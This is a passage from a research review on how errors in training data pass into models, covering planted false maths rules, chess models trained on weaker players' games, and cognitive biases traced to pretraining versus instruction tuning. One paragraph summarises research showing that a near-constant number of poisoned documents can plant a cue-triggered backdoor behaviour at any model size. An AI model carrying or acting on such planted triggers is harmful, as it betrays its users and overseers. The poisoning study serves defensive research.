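A rough calculation shows how much of the low scores this could explain. If a network trained on half-wrong data lost the same fraction of the right answer's probability as one trained on clean data, and otherwise matched its corpus, the probability it gave the right answer would be half the clean network's score.

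| Parameters | Clean corpus (%) | Half of that (%) | Measured with 64 false rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 64.1 | 32.1 | 22.3 |
| 12 million | 93.2 | 46.6 | 36.2 |
| 26 million | 97.3 | 48.7 | 43.9 |
| 86 million | 99.7 | 49.9 | 51.3 |

At the three smaller sizes, the measured share is 5 to 10 points lower than this estimate. The networks may learn mathematics less well when half of their examples are wrong. If so, the planted errors both teach false answers and make the network less able to find the true ones, and the clean control cannot fully separate these effects. Because a lack of skill lowers the share, a share below 50% is weak evidence that a network prefers false answers, while a share above 50% is much stronger evidence that it prefers true ones.

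With ordinary text, the measure can fail, and the clean control can reveal this. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs with others of the same type, either at random or by a fixed substitution, and then tested networks on paragraphs with a single name. With random substitution, each paragraph had an average of 2,764 possible false versions. Networks trained on unaltered Wikipedia text scored only 1.7–5.6%, against an ideal of 100%, because the small probabilities of thousands of false names together outweighed that of the right name. The 4.0% scored by the largest network trained on random substitutions is therefore not evidence of what it learned from them. With fixed substitutions, each paragraph had only one false version, and the networks averaged 52.4%, close to the even split found in mathematics.

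### New problems and larger networks

Networks trained on the main corpus are tested on problems they saw in training. For a harder test, Krestnikov trained networks on 500,000 texts and scored them on about 2,500 new problems. Some of these networks use the design of Qwen3, a more recent family of language models. The frequency-matching model scores between 50.0% and 51.3% on the new problems because a few false solutions happen to be identical to the right one.

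| Network | Random errors: aggregate share (%) | Coherent errors: aggregate share (%) | Clean corpus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 86 million | 45.5 | 52.4 | 91.0 |
| GPT-2 design, 202 million | 48.5 | 51.9 | 92.2 |
| GPT-2 design, 413 million | 51.2 | 50.5 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3 design, 418 million | 56.8 | 50.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 design, 474 million | 54.9 | 49.9 | 97.2 |

With random errors, only the Qwen3 networks clearly exceeded the frequency-matching score. The GPT-2 network with 413 million parameters is nearly the same size as the smaller Qwen3 network, but its two seeds scored 52.3% and 50.1%, so it's unclear whether that design exceeds the frequency-matching score. It also did worse on the clean corpus. The number of parameters therefore doesn't alone determine whether a network filters random errors, and how well it can do the mathematics seems to matter too. Krestnikov also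 replicated the experiment with networks of 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, each trained for less than half a pass through the data.

### Can the network predict the error?

An error can follow a rule that a network cannot learn. To test whether predictability is what matters, Krestnikov built corpora in which the problem determines the false answer. The false product of two numbers is the true product plus an amount from a fixed table of ten entries. One digit of the problem selects the entry in the easiest version, and two or three digits select it in harder versions.

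Comparing the right answer with only the false answer the table gives shows how far a network has learned the selector. A frequency-matching model that knows the selector scores 50%. One that can't tell which of the ten entries applies gives each a probability of 0.05 and scores 0.5/0.55, or 90.9%. At 474 million parameters, the networks scored 65.1% with a one-digit selector, 88.6% with two digits and 91.6% with three. They had partly learned the one-digit selector, learned very little of the two-digit one, and apparently not learned the three-digit one.

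The aggregate share was also below 50% with the one-digit selector and rose to about 50% as the selector became harder. This fits the idea that networks give more probability to errors they can predict. Krestnikov is more cautious, because the corpora with random and selected errors contained different problems, and a low share could also come from less confidence in the right answer. In another version, a scrambling function picked the false answers by an exact rule that no network could compute for a new problem. The result was almost the same as for random errors, at 49.1% against 49.6% for the 474-million-parameter network.

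How coherent an error is thus depends partly on the network learning it. A selector that is effectively random for a small network may be a learnable rule for a larger one, so larger networks could inherit errors that smaller ones ignore. The runs so far show no clear trend of this kind. Between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the score for the one-digit selector stayed between 63.8% and 71.8%.

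In the series with 1 to 64 false rules, networks trained with a single false rule favoured the truth at every size, which doesn't fit the simple contrast between random and coherent errors. The right answer's share was 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 63.0% at 12 million, 57.5% at 26 million and 55.6% at 86 million. Vote-splitting can't be the cause, since there was only one false form. Perhaps the false rule was harder to learn than the true one and larger networks learned it better, which would explain why the advantage shrinks.

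### How often the error occurs

When all wrong solutions follow the same rule, the networks clearly lean towards whichever system, right or wrong, is more common. In the second corpus, the smallest networks' pair accuracy was 47.2% when 50% of solutions were right, 27.8% at 40%, 14.7% at 30% and 9.6% at 20%. Vote-splitting does not affect these figures. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would already score 0% at 40%, so the networks reproduced the majority system only imprecisely.

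Random errors had less influence than their number would suggest. Krestnikov gave each problem one right solution and one, two or four random errors, and trained networks of 86 million parameters with two seeds each.

| Random errors per right solution | Right solutions in the corpus (%) | Aggregate share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 44.9 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 36.1 |

The right answer's absolute share falls, but its lead over its share in the corpus grows from 6 to 16 points. For problems with equally long solutions, the lead grows only from 7 to 11 points. At this size, the networks therefore discounted random errors, even when these outnumbered the right solutions four to one.

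A network's written answers can look much better than its aggregate share. After training on random errors, the 86-million-parameter networks solved 79.5% of the differentiation problems, 70.4% of the factoring problems and 61.0% of the equations. After training on coherent errors, they solved 56.5%, 38.3% and 45.7%. Vote-splitting could produce much of this gap if the network writes the most probable answer, because varied errors divide the probability among many wrong answers, each less probable than the correct one. The gap is therefore very informative about how useful the network is, but it is not good evidence that the network gives truth more weight than its corpus did.

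Both groups of networks faced the same limit in multi-step arithmetic. The networks trained on random errors solved none of these problems, although they could often pick the right solution from a pair. Writing the answer requires carrying digits exactly through several steps. Removing the planted errors would probably not fix these failures, so they look capacity-limited.

### Errors that belong to a source

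In these corpora, nothing marks a solution as wrong in advance. On the web, some sources are more reliable than others, and a network could learn which ones tend to contain errors. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group truthful sources together based on shared features, and calls such a group a persona.

Joshi and colleagues trained small four-layer networks on two kinds of corpus, both made up of equations attributed to invented authors. Each equation begins with its author's name and uses a made-up operator that has a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gives 5 or 1. In one kind of corpus, some authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others used it at most 20% of the time. In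 the other kind, each author was truthful about some operators and untruthful about others, so no group of authors was generally reliable.

In a further test, the networks completed equations by authors who had never used one of the operators. When the corpus had a reliable group of authors, the networks gave true answers for an author who had been truthful about the other three operators and false answers for one who had not. Without such a group there was no clear pattern, and the networks even tended to give false answers for the most truthful author. Both corpora included the true meaning of every operator, but the one without a reliable group had no link between being right about one operator and being right about another.

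Joshi and colleagues also trained probes to read the true and the false answer from the network just before it answered. Depending on the author, the probes recovered the true answer 92–100% of the time and the false one 79–96% of the time, far more often than other probes recovered the answer to an unrelated operation. The network seems to compute both answers and output the one that fits the author, much as larger models fine-tuned to answer wrongly on cue may still encode the right answer. If so, this network could have given the true answer, and its error was not capacity-limited.

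Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is easy in several ways. Every text names its author, true and false answers are equally hard to compute, and the truthful authors agree with one another on nearly everything. Their evidence from a larger model is mixed. Fine-tuning Alpaca, a chatbot model, on truthful answers from *TruthfulQA* raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions in the same test from 39.0% to 74.4%. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 9.8%. On a separate set of misconceptions, human judges found that truthful fine-tuning raised the share from 54.2% to only 59.4%, a gain within the margin of error, but that fine-tuning on false answers clearly lowered it, to 30.7%.

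A network can also learn to expect errors without seeing an author's name, if false statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found this pattern in a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event really happened. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be by chance. They then trained small networks on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both replaced at random. The networks first memorised the facts and later learned to separate true pairs from false ones, which helped them predict the second fact. "True" here means only the version that the corpus gives most often, so a network trained on a corpus that mostly repeats a popular misconception might group the misconception with true statements.

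### Share of the corpus or number of documents

Krestnikov's results depend on the proportion of wrong solutions, but the absolute number of planted errors can also matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text containing documents planted to teach an unwanted behaviour in response to a particular cue. Roughly the same number of planted documents was enough to teach the behaviour at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

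The two findings are compatible. The frequency-matching model depends on what follows a given context in the corpus. The cue appeared only in the planted documents, so the unwanted behaviour always followed it, however much clean text there was elsewhere. Krestnikov's false rules, by contrast, compete with correct solutions to the same kinds of problem. A popular misconception on the web is probably more like Krestnikov's case, since better-informed people write about the same subject. An error about something that hardly anyone else mentions is closer to the case of the planted cue.

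Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour. An experimenter who plants errors early in training and tests the model at the end may therefore underestimate how well it learned them.

### From small networks to large ones

Most of these experiments use networks far smaller than commercial models, because training from scratch is expensive and the design needs many runs. Some evidence suggests that small networks are a useful guide to how data affects larger ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models on ten corpora and compared how their losses changed from one corpus to the next. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally changed much like those of models with 760 million, even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The agreement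 was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests, particularly for the smallest models.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 corpora in pairs. In about 80% of the pairs, the corpus that gave better results at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion, so small-scale comparisons are helpful but not fully reliable for choosing a corpus.

Training settings can also distort comparisons between corpora. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a small change in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, could reverse which of two corpora looked better. The usual practice of training on both with identical settings can therefore put one at a disadvantage. With much smaller learning rates, the corpus rankings from small models agreed far better with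 those from larger, carefully tuned models. Krestnikov's first version used one learning rate for every corpus and size, the same rate at which Wang, Wu and colleagues found severe disagreement. This is less serious for a share measured within one trained network than for a comparison between corpora, but the learning rate could still affect how well each network learned the mathematics.

All three studies concern real text and overall performance, so they can't show whether a particular planted error would affect a large model in the same way. In Krestnikov's own experiments, how well a small network predicted a larger one's behaviour depended on the kind of error. For coherent errors in the main corpora, a network with 3.5 million parameters was a good guide to one more than 20 times larger. For random errors it was a poor guide, since its share of 18.6% didn't indicate that the larger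 network would favour the truth. Every network was trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may have been further from their limits, and the size trend mixes the effects of capacity and amount of training.

Human errors are harder to classify than planted ones. Some people make careless slips that vary from person to person, some share a misconception, and many do both. Averaging over many sources can cancel the slips but leaves the misconception. Determining how much of each a real corpus contains requires studying what people get wrong.

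## Chess models trained on the games of weaker players

Human chess games already contain errors, so researchers can study them without adding artificial ones. Lichess, a free chess website, publishes its games with the players' ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when the player loses. Someone rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the available points. Chess engines such as Stockfish play far better than any human and can estimate how much a move hurts a player's chances. An experimenter can therefore control how error-prone the training data is by leaving out stronger players' games, then check whether the trained model plays better than the players whose games it learned from.

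Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Transcendence*. They drew on a database of about one billion Lichess games and trained models with 50 million parameters on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. These are modest levels on Lichess, where the average rating is 1525 and only 5% of players are below 1000, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020). The models read each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. They received no rules, ratings or board positions.

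Each model then played 100 games against each of three Stockfish levels, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had rated 1552, 1842 and 2142. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but only when sampled at a temperature close to zero. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use the term "transcendence" for a model outperforming the best of the people who produced its data.

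### Why the most probable move can beat every player

At a sampling temperature of τ, the usual method gives a move with probability p a new probability proportional to p^(1/τ). At τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ approaches zero the most probable move gets almost all of the probability. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

Suppose k players contribute equally to the corpus, and player i makes move y in position x with probability pᵢ(y|x). The frequency-matching model then gives each move the average of the players' probabilities:

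q(y|x) = (1/k) · Σ pᵢ(y|x)

Now give every move a reward, such as the chance of winning after it, and write R for a player's average reward over a set of test positions. Rewards average in the same way as probabilities, so

R(q) = (1/k) · Σ R(pᵢ) ≤ the largest R(pᵢ)

Sampling from the learned mixture at temperature 1 therefore cannot beat the best player. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also prove that sampling beats the best player at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable move does. Choosing that move amounts to a plurality vote among the players.

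"Transcendence" proves that a model that always plays its most probable move can outperform the players it was trained on in two simple cases. In the first, a single player makes the best move with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks any legal move at random. With 30 legal moves and ρ = 0.9, the best move has a probability of 13% and every other move 3%, so the model plays perfectly although the player errs 87% of the time. In the second, each player is perfect in one kind of position and moves at random elsewhere. The model then plays perfectly in every kind, and it outperforms every player if the test includes at least two kinds of position.

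Both cases assume that wrong moves are spread evenly. An invented example compares this with an uneven spread. Players find the best move 40% of the time in each of two positions. In the first, six wrong moves get 10% each. In the second, 45% of players choose the same tempting blunder, and three other wrong moves get 5% each.

| Temperature | Best move played, scattered blunders | Best move played, shared blunder |
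|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 24% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature slightly helps even in the second position, because the stray errors lose probability before the popular blunder displaces the best move. At temperatures near zero, the model always makes the popular blunder. If 70 of 100 test positions are of the first kind and 30 of the second, a typical player finds 40 best moves and the greedy model finds 70. But the model errs in all 30 positions with a shared blunder, whereas the players erred 60% of the time. The greedy model keeps the inherited errors only where one wrong move is more popular than the right one. Krestnikov's coherent false rules, which every wrong solution followed, are an extreme case.

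Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the majority vote on facts instead of chess moves. They invented a network of facts about fictional entities and simulated experts who each knew a random share of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

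Abreu and colleagues propose another way for a model to avoid errors that many of its sources share. If people write more often about subjects they know, the corpus contains more of their correct statements than a poll of everyone would. This breaks the assumption that all sources contribute equally to every question, so a model could in principle beat the best source even when sampled at temperature 1. In their experiments, models trained on enough experts came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. This effect helps less in chess, because a player has to move in every position that arises.

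### How many chess errors people share

The theory treats each position as if many players had voted on it. In practice, almost every position after about move 15 is unique, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. To see where the improvement came from, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played near temperature zero. For each move, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to compare them with the move played. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually play reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, and that the vote removes many of the blunders.

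Many errors remained even near temperature zero, where the model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at temperature 1. A position can have several good moves, so not every other choice was a mistake, but the model's estimated chance of winning was still only about 40%.

The Maia networks, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained to predict human moves, provide evidence about which errors people share. Unlike the models in *Transcendence*, they take the board position as input. Each of the nine networks was trained on games by players in a single 100-point rating band, with bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65% of positions. This suggests that the most popular move is often the same among weak and stronger players, which helps explain how a vote among weak players can produce much stronger play.

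Some blunders are common choices too. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. A greedy model reproduces these blunders. The blunders it misses may be more scattered, or they may follow patterns that the network failed to learn. They also show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move that, according to the networks, people stop playing at a rating of about 1500. A perfect imitator of players below that level would inherit the error under greedy decoding.

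McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained other networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. The best network was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For positions that recur in many games, a similar network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of players would blunder. Chess errors are therefore far from random, but these results show only that people err in the same positions. Players could still choose different wrong moves in those positions, in which case the vote would remove the errors.

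### Playing weakly because the game looks weak

A model trained on games by players of many levels can predict moves better if it estimates the players' skill. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found that chess models do this without being given any ratings. Karvonen trained two models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on the same 16 million Lichess games, written as strings of characters. A probe on the larger model's activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

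Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference is a vector of 512 numbers that points from weak play to strong play in the space of activations. Adding a small multiple of this vector to the activations as the model plays should make it continue the game as stronger players would, and subtracting it should make it continue as weaker players would. Karvonen tested this in 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level, both from the usual starting position and after 20 random moves. The table gives the share of points won, with a draw counting as half a win.

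| Model and start | Unchanged (%) | Skill added (%) | Skill subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million, standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 25 million, standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 50 million, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Adding the direction raised the larger model's score by a factor of 2.6 in games that began with random moves. The model's parameters had not changed, and the direction was the same in every position, so the direction could not have indicated which move to make. The ability to find better moves must already have been in the network. Karvonen suggests that the random opening made the game resemble one between weak players and that the model continued it at that level. To check this, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. Much of the weak play after random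 moves was therefore imitation, and an evaluation that used only those games would have badly underestimated what the network could do.

From the standard start, the same method added only 2.7 points for the larger model. Karvonen attributes this to the average rating of the games in the corpus, 1690, which is above the model's own level. If the model is already playing as well as it can, making it imitate stronger players cannot help much. The same network thus seems to make capacity-limited errors from the standard start and inherited errors after random moves. Even with the added direction, its score after random moves was 29 points below its best score from the standard start. Some of that gap could come from random openings that left it in a bad position, or from its lack of training on such positions.

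In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on Maia-2, a single network that receives the board and the players' rating category as inputs. They collected over a million positions in which the network blundered at the lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. They retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, to choose the best move at every setting. On new positions in the lowest rating band, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on activations from the highest setting. Without retraining, strengthening internal features related to the threats and patterns in a position raised accuracy to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features.

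At the lowest setting, the network therefore already had all the information that the retrained layer needed, and it blundered because it was predicting a weak player. But Jiao and colleagues chose only positions that the network could solve at a higher setting, so their figures don't measure how many of its errors in ordinary play have this cause. They also found that probes detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, about equally well at every setting. Earlier probes in *Maia-2* (2024) had detected some concepts better at higher settings, so weaker settings may also change what the network represents.

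### Why the model capped at 1500 did not improve

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of diversity in the data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000 who makes random mistakes. To support this, they measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found the least variety in the dataset capped at 1500. However, they could only use positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the middlegame. Better players would also agree more often simply because more of them find the good move, so less variety does not show that they make the same mistakes when they do err.

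The limit may instead lie in the network, which is small and has to work out the position from a list of moves. Two models whose caps were 300 points apart both ended up near 1500, as one would expect if the network could not play much better than that. Karvonen's results also point this way. The 50-million-parameter model scored 64% against a Stockfish level rated at roughly 1300, which corresponds to a rating of about 1400, well below the average of its training games. The 25-million-parameter model scored 46% after the same number of passes through the same games, so at least the difference between them was capacity-limited. (Ratings from different opponents are only roughly comparable.)

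Anderson and colleagues report that the Maia networks, which take the board position as input, each play above the rating band they were trained on, much as a committee can outperform its members when their individual mistakes average out. Separate Lichess pages list the network trained on 1100-rated games at 1510 in rapid games and 1582 in slower ones. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence from a higher band. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, they had people play online against the Maia network closest to their level. Against opponents rated 2500, the closest network, trained on 1900-rated games, performed at 2138. Against opponents rated 1100, Maia performed at 1251, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the opponents and the speed of play.

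If a network trained on players rated around 1900 can outperform them, players above 1500 must make some errors that they don't share, so a lack of diversity is unlikely to be the whole reason for the failure. The comparison is imperfect because a Maia network is trained on one narrow rating band, while a capped corpus includes everyone below the cap.

A model can play above 1500 without seeing the board. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained Allie, a 355-million-parameter model that also reads only the moves, on 91 million games by players of all levels. When it was set to imitate a 2500-rated player and always chose the most probable move, it performed at 2260 against opponents of that level. When it sampled its moves at temperature 1, it performed at 2136. A perfect imitator of 2500-rated players would perform at about 2500, so most of the shortfall was not inherited from them. Searching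 through possible continuations, and searching more where a human would think longer, raised Allie's performance to 2528 with the same parameters and training data.

Smaller models may still lose track of the pieces. A probe on Karvonen's larger model correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy* objects that a few errors per thousand squares can affect many positions, because a board has 64 squares. At 99.6%, up to 26% of positions could contain an error, though some errors may come from the probe rather than the model. Illegal moves may also have lowered the ratings in *Transcendence*. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, and near temperature zero all five attempts would usually be identical.

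None of these studies varied model size under a fixed rating cap, which would be the most direct test. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained Allie at three sizes, but on the same uncapped games. Compared with the 355-million-parameter version, the 124-million version predicted human moves 1.2 percentage points less accurately and the 774-million version 0.3 points more accurately. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks that take the board position as input, and accuracy rose from 55.4% at 5 million parameters to 56.6% at 23 million and 57.1% at 79 million. These figures measure how well a model predicts human moves, including blunders, not how well it plays.

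If limited capacity caused the failure, larger models trained with the same 1500 rating cap should play better near temperature zero. If shared errors caused it, larger models should stay near 1500 or make the popular blunders more consistently. Training a network on the same games but giving it the board position directly would show how much of the difficulty comes from having to reconstruct the position.

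## Swapping fine-tuning data between pretrained models

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chatbot by instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. A systematic error in the chatbot could come from the pretraining corpus or the instruction data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to find out which by fine-tuning two pretrained models on each other's instruction data. They studied cognitive biases, systematic departures from a norm in human reasoning, such as the framing effect, where people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

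### Measuring a cognitive bias with paired prompts

Experimenters measure a cognitive bias by asking the same question in two ways. The control prompt is neutral, and the treatment prompt adds something that should not affect the answer. One test concerns anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The model plays a quality assurance manager who must decide how much testing equipment to devote to a new protocol. The control prompt asks, "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. No allocation is correct in itself, but a model that changes its answer because of the 74% is making a mistake. In simplified form, the score is

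score = k · (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the control answer and a₂ the treatment answer. The factor k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a shift in the human direction positive, so here it is −1. If a model chose 50% without the anchor and 70% with it (invented figures), it would score −(50 − 70)/70 ≈ 0.29.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 1,000 such tests for each of 30 cognitive biases and found each bias in at least some of 20 models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky used these tests and added two more biases. The score for these two is the share of treatment prompts on which the model picks a target option, minus the share of control prompts on which it does. A model that picks the option on 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts scores 0.20.

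Scores can also be negative. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), seven newer models shifted in the human direction on anchoring but in the opposite direction on framing. A score near zero is harder to interpret because the model may resist the bias or barely understand the question. For instance, a model that always picks the last option can score zero without reasoning well.

### Cognitive biases before and after instruction tuning

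The earlier paper *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. It tested the certainty effect, a preference for a sure prize over a gamble with a higher average payout, and belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible. The belief scores show how much more often a model judges an argument correctly when plausibility points to the right answer than when the argument is about made-up things. The OLMo figures in this table come from the later study.

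| Pretrained → tuned model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 → text-davinci-003 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B → Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| T5-11B → Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| OLMo-7B → OLMo-SFT | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.04 → −0.32 | 0.00 → 0.53 |

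Every score rose in the first three families, though the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. Human-written answers in the instruction data may have taught the models these cognitive biases, or the tuning may have brought out tendencies that were already there. One result for Mistral supports the second explanation. The pretrained model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's, when the prompt included a few unrelated questions with answers in the same format. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low even with such examples.

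Some of the rise may also reflect greater skill. In the GPT-3 family, the versions that judged arguments more accurately also had higher belief scores. A model has to follow an argument to some extent before a plausible conclusion can mislead it, so a weak model's low score may come from limited capacity.

### The two-by-two design

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because their training data and methods are public and because tuning had moved some of their scores in opposite directions. OLMo's original instruction data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's original instruction data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks, each a single instruction with an answer. The researchers fine-tuned each model on both datasets, a method they call cross-tuning. They used three random seeds for each of the four combinations, which gave them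 12 models to test on 32 cognitive biases.

If the instruction data determine a cognitive bias, models tuned on the same dataset should have similar scores. If its source lies in pretraining, models with the same pretrained base should. These are average scores over three seeds:

| Cognitive bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
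| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect and belief bias follow the pretrained model. Loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains, follows the instruction data. All six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher on it than all six tuned on Flan. Of these differences, only the one in belief bias also appears between the models' original tuned versions. On framing, for example, the original Flan-T5 scored 0.44 and the original OLMo-SFT 0.35.

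To save computation, the experimenters used LoRA, which leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged and trains a smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models achieved at least 85% of the original tuned models' gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But lighter tuning may preserve more of a pretrained model's behavior than full tuning would.

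### How much depends on the random seed

In these runs, the seed set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added parameters. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. An experimenter with only one of those models could have reported a strong effect in either direction.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky treat a score between −0.088 and 0.088 as neutral. This threshold accounts for chance variation over 1,000 test questions, but not for variation between training runs, which is about as large. The standard deviation between runs with different seeds, averaged over the 32 cognitive biases, ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 across the four combinations of pretrained model and fine-tuning data.

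They argue that averaging over seeds recovers a stable pattern. The averaged scores correlated with those of the original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, and about two-thirds of the scores matched by their criteria. But many of these matches are between scores near zero. The original models had 28 scores outside the neutral range, and most of the seeds went in the same direction in only 12 of these cases. Differences in the tuning method may explain some of the mismatches.

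### How clearly the models group by pretraining

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and measured how well the models clustered. They calculated each model's silhouette score by taking its average distance to models in the nearest other group, subtracting its average distance to other models in its own group, and dividing by the larger of the two distances. Averaged over all models, the score is 1 if the groups are perfectly tight and separate and about 0 if they overlap completely.

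They repeated the analysis with about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios. They also applied it to six models that other developers had fully fine-tuned from Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another instruction dataset. The K-means algorithm forms groups from the scores alone.

| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 scores | OLMo and T5, scenario scores | Llama2 and Mistral, scenario scores |
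|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by pretrained model gives a clearly higher score than grouping by instruction data in every column. For OLMo and T5, K-means clusters based on the scenario scores matched the pretrained models with only two exceptions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky conclude that pretraining is the main influence on cognitive biases and that instruction tuning makes smaller adjustments. The result for Llama2 and Mistral suggests that the pattern is not just a product of LoRA.

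In absolute terms, however, a silhouette of 0.104 is very weak. A common rule of thumb, used in *Classifying development stages of primeval European beech forests*, is that an average below 0.25 indicates no substantial structure. High scores are harder to reach in many dimensions, and *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering* (2025) points out that the highest possible score depends on the dataset, so such cutoffs are only rough guides. The distances are easier to interpret. Models with different pretraining were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining (1.33 against 1.18).

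By a rough calculation from the published scores, about 20% of the variation among the 12 models is associated with the pretrained model, 13% with the instruction data and 11% with particular combinations of the two. The remaining 56% is between seeds of the same combination. Chance differences between seeds would alone produce about 7% for each of the other three sources.

The significance test is also less convincing because it treats every model as independent, although models that differ only in their seed are repeats of the same combination. It compares the real grouping with 100 random shuffles of the model labels. If whole combinations were shuffled instead, the p-value could never fall below the usual 5% threshold, because four combinations can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The six Llama2 and Mistral models can be split into groups of three in only ten ways, which is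 also too few.

### Fitting the two findings together

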